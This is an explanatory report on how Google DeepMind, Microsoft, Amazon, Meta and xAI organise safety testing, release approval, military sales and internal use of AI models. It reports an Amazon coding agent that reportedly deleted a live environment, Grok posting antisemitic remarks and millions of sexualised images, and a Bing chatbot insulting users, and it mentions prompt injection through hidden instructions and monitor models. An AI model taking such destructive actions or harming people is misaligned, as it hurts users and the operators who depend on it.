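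If they are right, this division of work makes some sense. To find out whether Gemini could help someone make a nerve agent, testers mainly need chips, time, outside experts and a copy of the model without its safeguards. The lab could give another division all of these. Testers need to know much more about a model's training to find out whether it is learning to deceive its developers, or to measure how far AI is speeding up Google's own AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to judge this speedup partly from its own progress, which people inside the lab can see most easily.

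The move could even help, because the team no longer works for Kavukcuoglu, who has to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If its members think a model isn't ready, their new boss, the head of global affairs, can take it to Pichai without going through the head of the lab. That works only if the new boss is willing to use influence on a technical dispute and the team still learns about problems in time.

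### Who can stop a Gemini release?

A safety team's place on the organisation chart matters most when someone decides whether to release a model. At Google, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026). Products that use the models go through separate reviews elsewhere in the company.

DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams behind them. In March 2026 its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. A second council, under co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future AGI. It isn't clear whether the September move changed either council.

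The *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google updated on 17 April 2026, governs the tests for the most serious dangers. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. For each of these, Google defines at least one "critical capability level", the point at which a model without extra safeguards might contribute to severe harm. In the April update, Google added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, for harm that is significant but not severe.

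Before the first public release of a new frontier model, staff assess how close it is to these levels. For the critical levels, they also set alert thresholds meant to warn them before a model gets there. If the model crosses an alert threshold, they investigate further and plan a response, usually stronger security or more safeguards. They then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a model that has reached a critical level, they also need a safety case, a written argument that it is safe enough to release.

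These rules leave a good deal to judgement. A later version of the same model needs a full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. An unnamed "appropriate governance function" can also waive the assessment for low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, so it matters whom the assessors work for.

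When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may also consider what other companies have already released. If a competitor's model can do the same things with few safeguards, Google's version adds little danger. This is reasonable, but it makes a release easier to justify when Google has fallen behind. A manager in a hurry would also have a reason to exaggerate how similar the two models are.

The Launch Review forum can stop a release by withholding approval. Kavukcuoglu and Pichai can presumably hold back a model too, and the group board could do so through Pichai. Google says the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates and advises, and its AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors, only makes recommendations. Nothing Google has published gives the safety staff a veto over Pichai.

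Google DeepMind's April framework has a new section on governance, but a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found it short on detail. The GovAI piece, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels and tighter security but criticises Google for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ran into the same problem.

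Google also doesn't appear to have published who sits on the Launch Review forum or how often it has refused a model, so the September move is hard to assess. The move could matter a great deal if the responsibility team had seats on the forum and lost them. But if the forum always consisted of people responsible for shipping Gemini, the testers could only advise it, and they can still do that from global affairs.

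DeepMind already had a way to make testers more independent without moving them out of the lab. In its first technical report on Gemini, published in December 2023, Google said that people outside the model development team ran the final safety tests. They kept the test questions secret and gave the developers only general findings, so that nobody could train the model to pass. This protects the results from the developers, but a boss in charge of both groups could still put pressure on the testers.

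### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Microsoft has long had an arrangement like Google's new one. Its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules for AI, is part of the legal and corporate affairs department, which also handles the company's lobbying. Under the framework Microsoft published in February 2025, the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deploying a model with dangerous capabilities. They must be satisfied that staff honestly tried to find out what the model can do. Microsoft's internal auditors and board also oversee the process.

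Microsoft once had a second team, Ethics and Society, which worked directly with product designers and had about 30 members in 2020. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft cut the team to seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. The office in the legal department survived. This is only one case, but it fits the view that safety teams inside product organisations are easier to cut when speed becomes the priority.

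A committee above the product teams can also fail, whatever its powers, if the teams don't bring it their plans. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024.

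Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, is more specific about who must be told when a model passes a critical threshold. The testers report it to the senior vice president responsible for building the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the safeguards and decide whether to launch. Because the report goes to three departments, the head of the AI team can't quietly ignore it. But the rule applies only after a model has passed the threshold, so it doesn't help if a manager discourages the tests that would have found the problem.

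Meta's 2025 framework was vaguer, because Meta did not say which executives belonged to the leadership team that could approve a release, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. Research and product teams assessed the remaining risk before that team decided. Meta had broken up its central Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of the members to its generative AI product division, a few months before Google made a similar change.

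Senior executives have the final say in all three companies, wherever the testers work. Amazon's rule seems the most useful for a safety employee, because it guarantees that a warning reaches someone outside the lab. Google could adopt the same rule in reverse by requiring DeepMind to tell the responsibility team whenever a model in training comes close to a dangerous level.

### Signs that testing has become weaker

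Outsiders can't watch the tests, but some of the results become public. One sign that the move did harm would be safety reports coming out later relative to the models they cover. In March 2025, Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing even a short summary of its tests. That November, it published a report on its tests alongside Gemini 3 Pro. The responsibility team was inside DeepMind both times, so one late report after September wouldn't prove that the move was to blame. Several late reports in a row would be more worrying, especially for major models.

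Test coverage is probably a better measure. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and had outside companies, including Apollo Research, assess the model. Future reports could show whether Google still tests every area in its framework, uses outside testers and examines a version of the model close to the one it releases. Google was still developing Gemini 4 in August 2026, so at least some tests of that model probably came after the move.

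There isn't much to compare these reports with. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, though the company publishes shorter summaries called model cards. Google also writes the reports itself, and a team that has become more cautious about legal risk might run the same tests but publish less about them.

Staff departures are harder to interpret. If about nine members of a 90-person team normally leave each year, 12 departures would mean little, but 20 would be hard to explain by chance. Even then, the move might not be the cause. Rival developers were offering researchers large sums before their expected stock market listings, and the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned in June, before news of the move, over Google's deal with the Pentagon. A fairer test would compare the team's departure rate with that of the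 safety staff who stayed in DeepMind, the method Hausman used for nuclear reactors. If the rates were the same, the move probably wasn't the reason people left.

The most direct evidence would be how many days the team has with the final version of each model before release, and whether Google has ever delayed a launch because of the team's findings. Google could publish both without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

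## Who decides what the models may be used for when another division sells them?

After Google approves a Gemini model for release, it still has to decide who may buy it and for what. Google DeepMind builds the models, and Google Cloud sells them to businesses and governments. American government agencies usually buy from Google Public Sector, a subsidiary within the cloud business. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million for work across "warfighting and enterprise domains". HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the legal party as Google Public Sector LLC, not DeepMind.

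A lab can keep its promise and still have its models used for what the promise was meant to prevent. Suppose a lab promises never to build weapons, but the company's cloud division sells an army access to the lab's general-purpose model, and the army connects it to software that picks targets. Neither division has broken a promise, because the lab built no weapon and the cloud division promised nothing. To prevent this, the promise would have to bind the whole company and cover sales as well as design. The condition that DeepMind's founders set when they sold DeepMind in 2014 was broad enough, at least in Hassabis's wording, which Transformer quotes. It ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, but no outsider could enforce it.

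### The AI Principles

In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract, and Sundar Pichai then published AI Principles for the whole company, including Cloud as well as the researchers. Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

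This still allowed many uses, because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model. Google also didn't rule out military customers. By 2024, according to TIME, it was selling DeepMind's technology to several governments and militaries, including Israel's, as part of its cloud software. That May, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to investigate whether armies and arms makers were using Google Cloud, end military access to DeepMind's technology, and create a body to prevent such access in future. But the contracts belonged to Google Cloud, and one DeepMind employee had told TIME a month earlier that this wasn't "really our decision any more".

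Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Cloud's customers had to obey Google's terms of service. Neither statement ruled out an army using the lab's technology to choose targets, because the first covered only DeepMind's own work and the second helped only if Google could detect violations. Several Google workers told TIME that the company could see little of what its government customers did. Google had met none of the letter's demands after three months.

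In February 2025 Google removed the list of banned uses from the principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025). In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis also justified the change by saying that capable models were now widely available and democratic values were under threat. He added that the benefits of any project still had to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm" and that Google had the right committees to judge this.

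Hassabis has since said that nothing about the principles has changed. That is partly right, because the 2018 version already weighed benefits against risks. But it also banned some uses outright, and an executive who wanted a contract couldn't get around those bans by citing the contract's benefits. Without them, the decision depends on who weighs the benefits and risks and how much they know about what the customer will do.

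### The classified contract

Google's military business grew quickly after the revision. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose a government version of Gemini for its about three million staff, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). TechSpot reported that the next month Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, told the lab's employees that the company was "leaning more" into national security work. Hassabis said he was comfortable with that, according to the same report.

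The Pentagon was also pressing AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, including on classified networks. In February 2026, about 250 staff in DeepMind and Google's research division petitioned Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human control. On 27 April, more than 560 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They wrote that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google signed a deal for classified work at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

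The conflict was at least as much between staff and management as between the lab and Cloud. The head of the lab had defended the policy, while hundreds of people in both divisions opposed it. About two-fifths of the signers worked in the AI division and a similar share in Cloud, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). Cloud employs far more people, so a larger share of the lab's staff probably objected.

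The known terms come from press reports. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agree that the military "should not" use Gemini to monitor people inside the United States on a mass scale, or to run autonomous weapons that humans don't properly supervise. Google cannot veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* calls the wording on weapons and surveillance advisory. It adds that classified networks are not connected to the public internet, so Google can't see what the military asks Gemini or what it does with the answers.

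Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the terms as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). This directly affects DeepMind's safety work, because the lab relies partly on filters and monitoring for misuse when it judges a model safe enough to release. A customer who can have the filters changed, on a network Google can't monitor, may use a version that nobody at DeepMind has assessed. It isn't publicly known whether the lab tests the adjusted versions.

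Google described the contract as an amendment to its existing one. It gives the Pentagon API access, which lets the military's software send requests to Google's commercial models. Google says it isn't building special models for the military. The company called this "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

### The drone contest

On 11 February, Google had withdrawn from a different military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry was among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". Some employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*,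 which reprints Bloomberg's report.

If the ethics review was the real reason, Google can still refuse a military project without the 2018 bans. But the reviewers knew what the drone software was for, whereas a contract for any lawful purpose gives them no particular use to assess, and they won't learn about the uses later if the work is on a classified network. Weighing benefits against risks therefore works worst for the broadest contracts, which could also lead to the most harm.

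### Alex Turner's proposal

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who resigned over the deal, had spent about three months trying to stop it and has published a long account of his efforts. It is only his version, and he left out most of what people told him in private, so readers can't check some of his judgements. For example, he infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean may have pushed hard in private and lost.

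Turner first wrote to Dean in February about Google's cloud sales to immigration agencies. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, but none of them replied. When the Pentagon's demands became public, Turner organised the petition to Dean and sent memos to Google's lawyers. Senior managers told him throughout March that Google would not accept such terms.

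Turner also used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal. Over lunch on 17 March he suggested that Dean lead a new review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal 26 days after Turner wrote to Hassabis. Turner learned of it from a group chat, and he says Google never announced it internally.

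Under the proposal's two main rules, Google's AI could not help select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and nobody could use it to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A review body of seven senior employees, appointed by the chief scientist and including two from Cloud, would advise on contracts. Members would stand aside from deals they had worked on, and the body could delay a contract by at most ten days.

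Pichai could have overruled the body, but Google would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI staff. Google would also have had to give notice and reveal any unresolved findings if it wanted to abolish the body. Turner thought Google had quietly dropped the 2018 principles, and he wanted to make that harder to do with the new rules.

The ten-day limit deals well with the worry that Google might lose the contract because of a review, because Google signed 72 days before the Pentagon's 8 July deadline for suppliers to accept the new terms. The yearly report is a weaker protection, because staff might learn of a contract many months after the military had begun using the models. The body would also have depended heavily on the chief scientist. Dean left in August, and Hassabis, who had defended dropping the weapons ban, is now Alphabet's chief scientist.

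Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his rules. Google would then have had to choose between losing the contract and overruling its own reviewers, knowing its staff would find out, and it might well have signed anyway.

### Pressure from staff after the deal

Opposition continued after the contract was signed. A Google director resigned in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, left in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

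London staff who want a union are asking Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. On 12 November, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that a win would give about 1,200 London employees union representation and the organisers hope more than half of them will vote.

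Winning the ballot might not change much about military sales. When the committee imposes union recognition on a British employer, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over its choice of customers. A right to refuse certain work would help an engineer assigned to a drone project more than it would help one who improves Gemini's reasoning, because the same improvement reaches schools, hospitals and the Pentagon.

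### The case for deciding at the top

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended the Pentagon contract in a memo the day after Google signed it. The Financial Times article *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* reports that he called AI "not appropriate" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But he argued that democracies benefit when technology companies stay engaged with them, and that governments can already use open-source AI for national security. The AI responsibility team has been in Walker's department since September, so its testers report to an executive who defended the sale.

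There is a good democratic argument for Google's position. Voters choose the governments that make the laws on war and surveillance, and courts can enforce those laws. Nobody elected DeepMind's researchers, many of whom live in London and can't vote in American elections. If a few hundred of them could block a lawful contract, they would have more say over another country's defence than most of its citizens do. The Trump administration made a similar argument against Anthropic, saying a start-up had no right to dictate national policy.

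However, when a company declines a contract, the government can buy elsewhere, as it did when Palantir took over the Project Maven work after Google left. The law also has gaps. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance without breaking the law. And if a model runs on a classified network, outsiders may never learn of a use they would want a court to examine.

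The democratic argument supports clear laws on military AI, which would bind Google whoever made the decision. It doesn't show that Pichai should decide instead of the lab, since nobody elected him either. Until such laws exist, Google has ordinary business reasons to decide centrally, because a customer needs one answer and only headquarters can weigh a contract's effects on the whole company. Headquarters could still hear from a review body like Turner's before deciding.

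### Group structure or government pressure?

Anthropic, which has no parent company, refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this in court. It was open to some military work, and had entered the same drone contest that Google left, having concluded that its entry stayed within its own limits.

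OpenAI, like Anthropic, has no parent, but it signed soon after the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, all four of which develop AI inside a larger group, accepted similar terms. Two of the six developers are stand-alone, so even if ownership made no difference, there would be a one-in-three chance that the only one to refuse was stand-alone. Anthropic's refusal is therefore very weak evidence that having a parent makes a developer more likely to give in. Government pressure explains the agreements better, because it affected all six companies. Anthropic may have refused more because of its founders and its unusual governance than because it lacks a parent.

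A larger company may still be easier to pressure than a standalone developer. An order like the one against Anthropic could have ended Google's sales of cloud services and office software to the military, as well as its sales of Gemini.

Group structure may have mattered more after the contracts were signed. OpenAI faced staff protests and a boycott of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on using its systems to spy on Americans. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out some kinds of surveillance that Google's did not, though OpenAI has published only part of it. Google faced less public criticism, perhaps because it signed two months later, when such deals were no longer new. Its critics also had a harder time finding the person responsible. They had appealed to Dean, Hassabis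 and Pichai, but a sales subsidiary in Virginia held the contract.

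## What risks arise when a group uses its models across its own businesses?

When a group uses a model in its own businesses, its divisions don't need a contract with each other, and outsiders may not hear about it until something goes wrong. Google's sale to the Pentagon, by contrast, required a contract, which lawyers had to read and journalists could learn about. Internal deployment can mean a researcher trying out an unfinished model, or a social network offering its owner's chatbot to hundreds of millions of people.

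### From the lab to the public

The lab's own researchers usually get a new model first and use it to write code, run experiments and grade other models' answers. The lab's managers decide how much access the model gets, with advice from security staff. The lab may have tested for some dangerous capabilities by then, but a release review usually comes later. A model with hidden flaws could leave errors in the code that trains or tests its successor. In 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research also warned that a lab could use AI to speed up its own research so much that governments and the public would no longer know what the lab could do.

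Sister divisions may use the lab's models in their engineering and operations. A cloud division might let an agent, a model that can take actions on a computer by itself, repair its servers. The division's own engineering managers and security staff normally review such uses. If the model is already on sale, it has been through the lab's release tests, but those mostly measure whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. They don't show whether it would delete a billing system it was asked to fix. An agent could also expose customers' data or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

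A sister division can also build the model into a product for the public. The lab has usually tested the model already, and the division reviews the product. But the division adds its own instructions, tools and audience, any of which can change how the model behaves. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in its Chrome browser, it added protections specific to that product. According to Google, a second model blocks actions that don't match what the user wanted, and users must confirm purchases, social media posts and the use of their passwords.

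### Why a group has more at stake

Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every million tasks. At a stand-alone developer where 2,000 employees each give it 20 tasks a day, this would happen about once every 25 working days. With 100,000 employees across a group using it at the same rate, it would happen about twice a day. A pre-release trial of 10,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

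Each mistake could also do more damage. An agent at a stand-alone developer can harm that developer's research and products, but one inside Amazon or Google may be able to reach machines that run other companies' websites. The group may have given an engineer broad access years ago because it trusted the engineer's judgement. An agent that acts with the engineer's permissions gets the same access, though it hasn't earned the same trust.

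Employees may be pressed to use a model they distrust by managers who track how often they use it, while outside customers can buy a different one. Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked adoption, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Stand-alone developers can put similar pressure on their staff, but in a group it reaches many people who have never worked on AI and know little about the model's weaknesses.

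### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in late 2022 is the best-documented case of a product team going ahead without a safety review. OpenAI was Microsoft's partner, not one of its divisions, so the case is only a rough guide to what happens inside a group.

The two companies had set up their joint safety board in 2021. In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft said they had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". A trial on members of the public seems to count as one or the other, but Microsoft ran such a trial without waiting for the board's approval.

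OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a 2026 New Yorker investigation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't mention the test at a board meeting, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

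The public learned of the test in June 2024, about a year and a half later, from former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He told The New York Times that some of his colleagues believed Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied the claim, but the company later retracted its denial.

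It isn't clear that the test harmed anyone. Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Bing's chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". But Microsoft said in a statement reported by Semafor that it had been testing chatbots in India since late 2020 using earlier models, so GPT-4 may not have written the insult.

The following February, after Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely, the chatbot told a New York Times journalist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Microsoft's technology chief said such faults were "impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for testing a chatbot on real users, but someone had complained of similar behaviour on Microsoft's own forum nearly three months earlier.

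OpenAI and Microsoft's joint board failed partly because nobody had authority over both companies. A group's chief executive can order a product team to wait for the lab's review, which neither Altman nor OpenAI's directors could do at Microsoft. However, as an independent company, OpenAI could have taken the dispute to court or to the press, while a lab that is a division of the group would have had to persuade the chief executive.

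### Amazon's coding agent

In July 2025 Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent that it also sells to other companies. That December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the group's cloud division, let Kiro change Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

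Amazon publicly disputed this account. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The Decoder reports that the region was one of two in mainland China. The damage was minor compared with an AWS outage two months earlier, which took many companies' apps and websites offline for 15 hours.

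Employees also said an earlier disruption involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the Q Developer incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the problem was in another part of Amazon, but Amazon didn't identify the system involved in either statement.

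Amazon and its employees agree that an AI tool was involved in the December incident and that the permissions were too broad. Kiro normally asks before it acts, but the engineer using it had more access than Amazon expected, and nobody required a second person to approve the change. Amazon is right that a human with the same access could have deleted the environment, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system. Permissions that are safe for a cautious person may therefore be too broad for an agent.

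Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer its explanation, because customers might not buy a coding agent that had caused an outage. But it responded by requiring a second person's review for access to live systems and giving staff more training, which makes sense whoever was at fault. The old rule that two people must approve a change might have prevented the outage, but testing whether Kiro could help build a weapon would not have.

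### Grok on X

X and xAI, which makes Grok, have belonged to the same company since March 2025. Grok has an account on X, where it publicly answers users' questions. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without a review.

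On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and, four days later, apologised for what it called "horrific behavior". It said a software change, live for 16 hours, had given Grok old instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI removed the instructions and said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts.

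If xAI's explanation is right, testing the model alone before release would not have revealed the problem. The company would have had to test it with the instructions X was using, on the kind of posts people write there. The review it had promised in May either didn't cover this change or didn't catch the danger.

A much larger failure began on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, separately estimated how many were sexualised.

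| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from late December to early January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The non-profit found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok made 4.6 million images in the period studied. At the sample's rate, about 23,000 of those would be sexualised images of children. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, if the reviewers classified the images correctly. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. His statement doesn't necessarily conflict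 with the non-profit's count, which also included people in underwear or swimwear. The non-profit's totals also don't show how many of the people pictured had agreed to the images.

X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January. The following week it blocked requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing and said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and the sexual exploitation of children. But Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app or website. In February, Reuters got Grok to make sexualised pictures of people even after telling it that those people hadn't consented, and in April NBC News found that Grok was still posting such images publicly, as Satter and colleagues report.

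Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed two weeks later. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The Irish data protection authority began an inquiry in February, and Canada, Brazil, India and California also saw inquiries. In April Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors, who were investigating possible complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, among other allegations. SpaceX, which bought xAI during these events, has since set aside money for possible legal losses.

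Musk controlled both the lab and the social network, so he had the power to stop the images quickly. But common ownership also removed an independent customer who might have objected. A separate owner of X could have dropped Grok once it began causing criminal investigations, though that owner might also have liked the extra traffic. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images.

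### What a group can learn from its own staff

Having many employees makes accidents more likely in a group, but it also helps the group find faults before customers do. In the earlier example of an agent that goes wrong once in a million tasks, a group with 100,000 employees would run 10 million tasks in a five-day week and see about ten failures. A developer with 2,000 employees would run 200,000 tasks and have only an 18% chance of seeing even one failure.

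A group can also examine its own failures more closely than its customers'. Business customers often forbid a supplier to read their data, and they may not want to admit that they gave an agent too much access. After the Kiro incident, Amazon could inspect its own records and interview its own engineers, and it wrote an internal report. Its findings could help protect Kiro's outside customers, who may also be giving the agent too much access.

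Employees don't behave like the general public. Few engineers would use a work account to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a trial among xAI's staff would probably not have shown how X's users would treat Grok. Employees are better placed to find faults in coding agents, because they use them in the same way as many customers. But they also have to report those faults, and a manager trying to meet a target for AI use may not encourage that. A group could learn a good deal at lower risk by first giving agents access to systems that are easy to restore, and to important ones only after a trial without serious failures.

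### What the safety frameworks cover

Developers wrote their safety frameworks mainly to govern releases to outsiders. The versions and updates that the five American groups published in 2025 vary widely in how much they cover internal use.

| Company | Operative words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Google (September 2025) | "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk" | How many users count as "large-scale" |
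| Meta (2025) | If the risk is high, only "a core research team" may have access | How widely staff may use a model before tests show a high risk |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Will "pause development and deployment" if it can't reduce a risk enough | Whether use by another Microsoft division counts as deployment |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Won't deploy models above its thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place" | Whether use inside Amazon counts as deployment |
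| xAI, now part of SpaceX (August 2025) | Sets "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" | Whether use by staff in the rest of the group counts |

Google's rule requires a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release, but only for models that reach the critical levels for speeding up AI research. A model that was dangerously good at breaking into computers would not trigger the rule, even if thousands of Google engineers used it.

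Meta's rule was the strictest because it would have denied Facebook and Instagram staff any access to a high-risk model. xAI's rule was among the weakest, and one of its criteria was that Grok should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

These rules would probably not have prevented Amazon's outage or Grok's posts, because the companies wrote them for much larger disasters. Amazon's rule may not even have applied to Kiro, because the framework covers models "developed by Amazon" and Kiro ran on Anthropic's Claude models at launch.

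Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. A group could remove much of the remaining doubt about what counts as deployment by defining it as any use of a model by people outside the team that built it. A sister division's first use of a new model would then trigger the same review as its first use by a paying customer.

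## What can the group's board see and do?

A group's directors can usually overrule any manager in the company, but they depend on those managers for most of what they know. They don't test models or attend release meetings. When managers decide a model is safe enough to sell or use inside the group, the directors may hear only that it met the company's standards.

### How a warning reaches the directors

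Suppose a tester at Google finds that an unreleased model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. The tester's manager adds this to twenty other findings. The head of the department tells Sundar Pichai that the model is approaching a critical level but hasn't reached it. Pichai's staff then write a risk report for the directors, in which the virus may get one line alongside antitrust cases, attacks on the cloud business and a fall in advertising prices. The directors can't tell how confident the testers were, or whether they had two days or two weeks to test the model, even though nobody has lied.

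Some warnings won't reach the board at all. If warnings have to pass through four managers, and each passes on 80% of the serious ones, only 41% of serious warnings get through, compared with 80% if there is one manager. But a shorter route brings more false alarms, and directors have little time to sort them. A board that meets six times a year for six hours each time has 36 hours for everything, including the accounts, executives' pay and acquisitions. In a group with half a dozen large businesses, AI safety might get two or three of those hours.

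Directors may also lack the knowledge to question what they hear. Alphabet is better off than most companies because its board in 2025 included the computer scientist John Hennessy, its chair, and Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for her work on enzymes. A former banker would find it harder to ask whether the testers had used a version of the model without its safeguards. But even an expert would need more than a summary of the result to judge a test.

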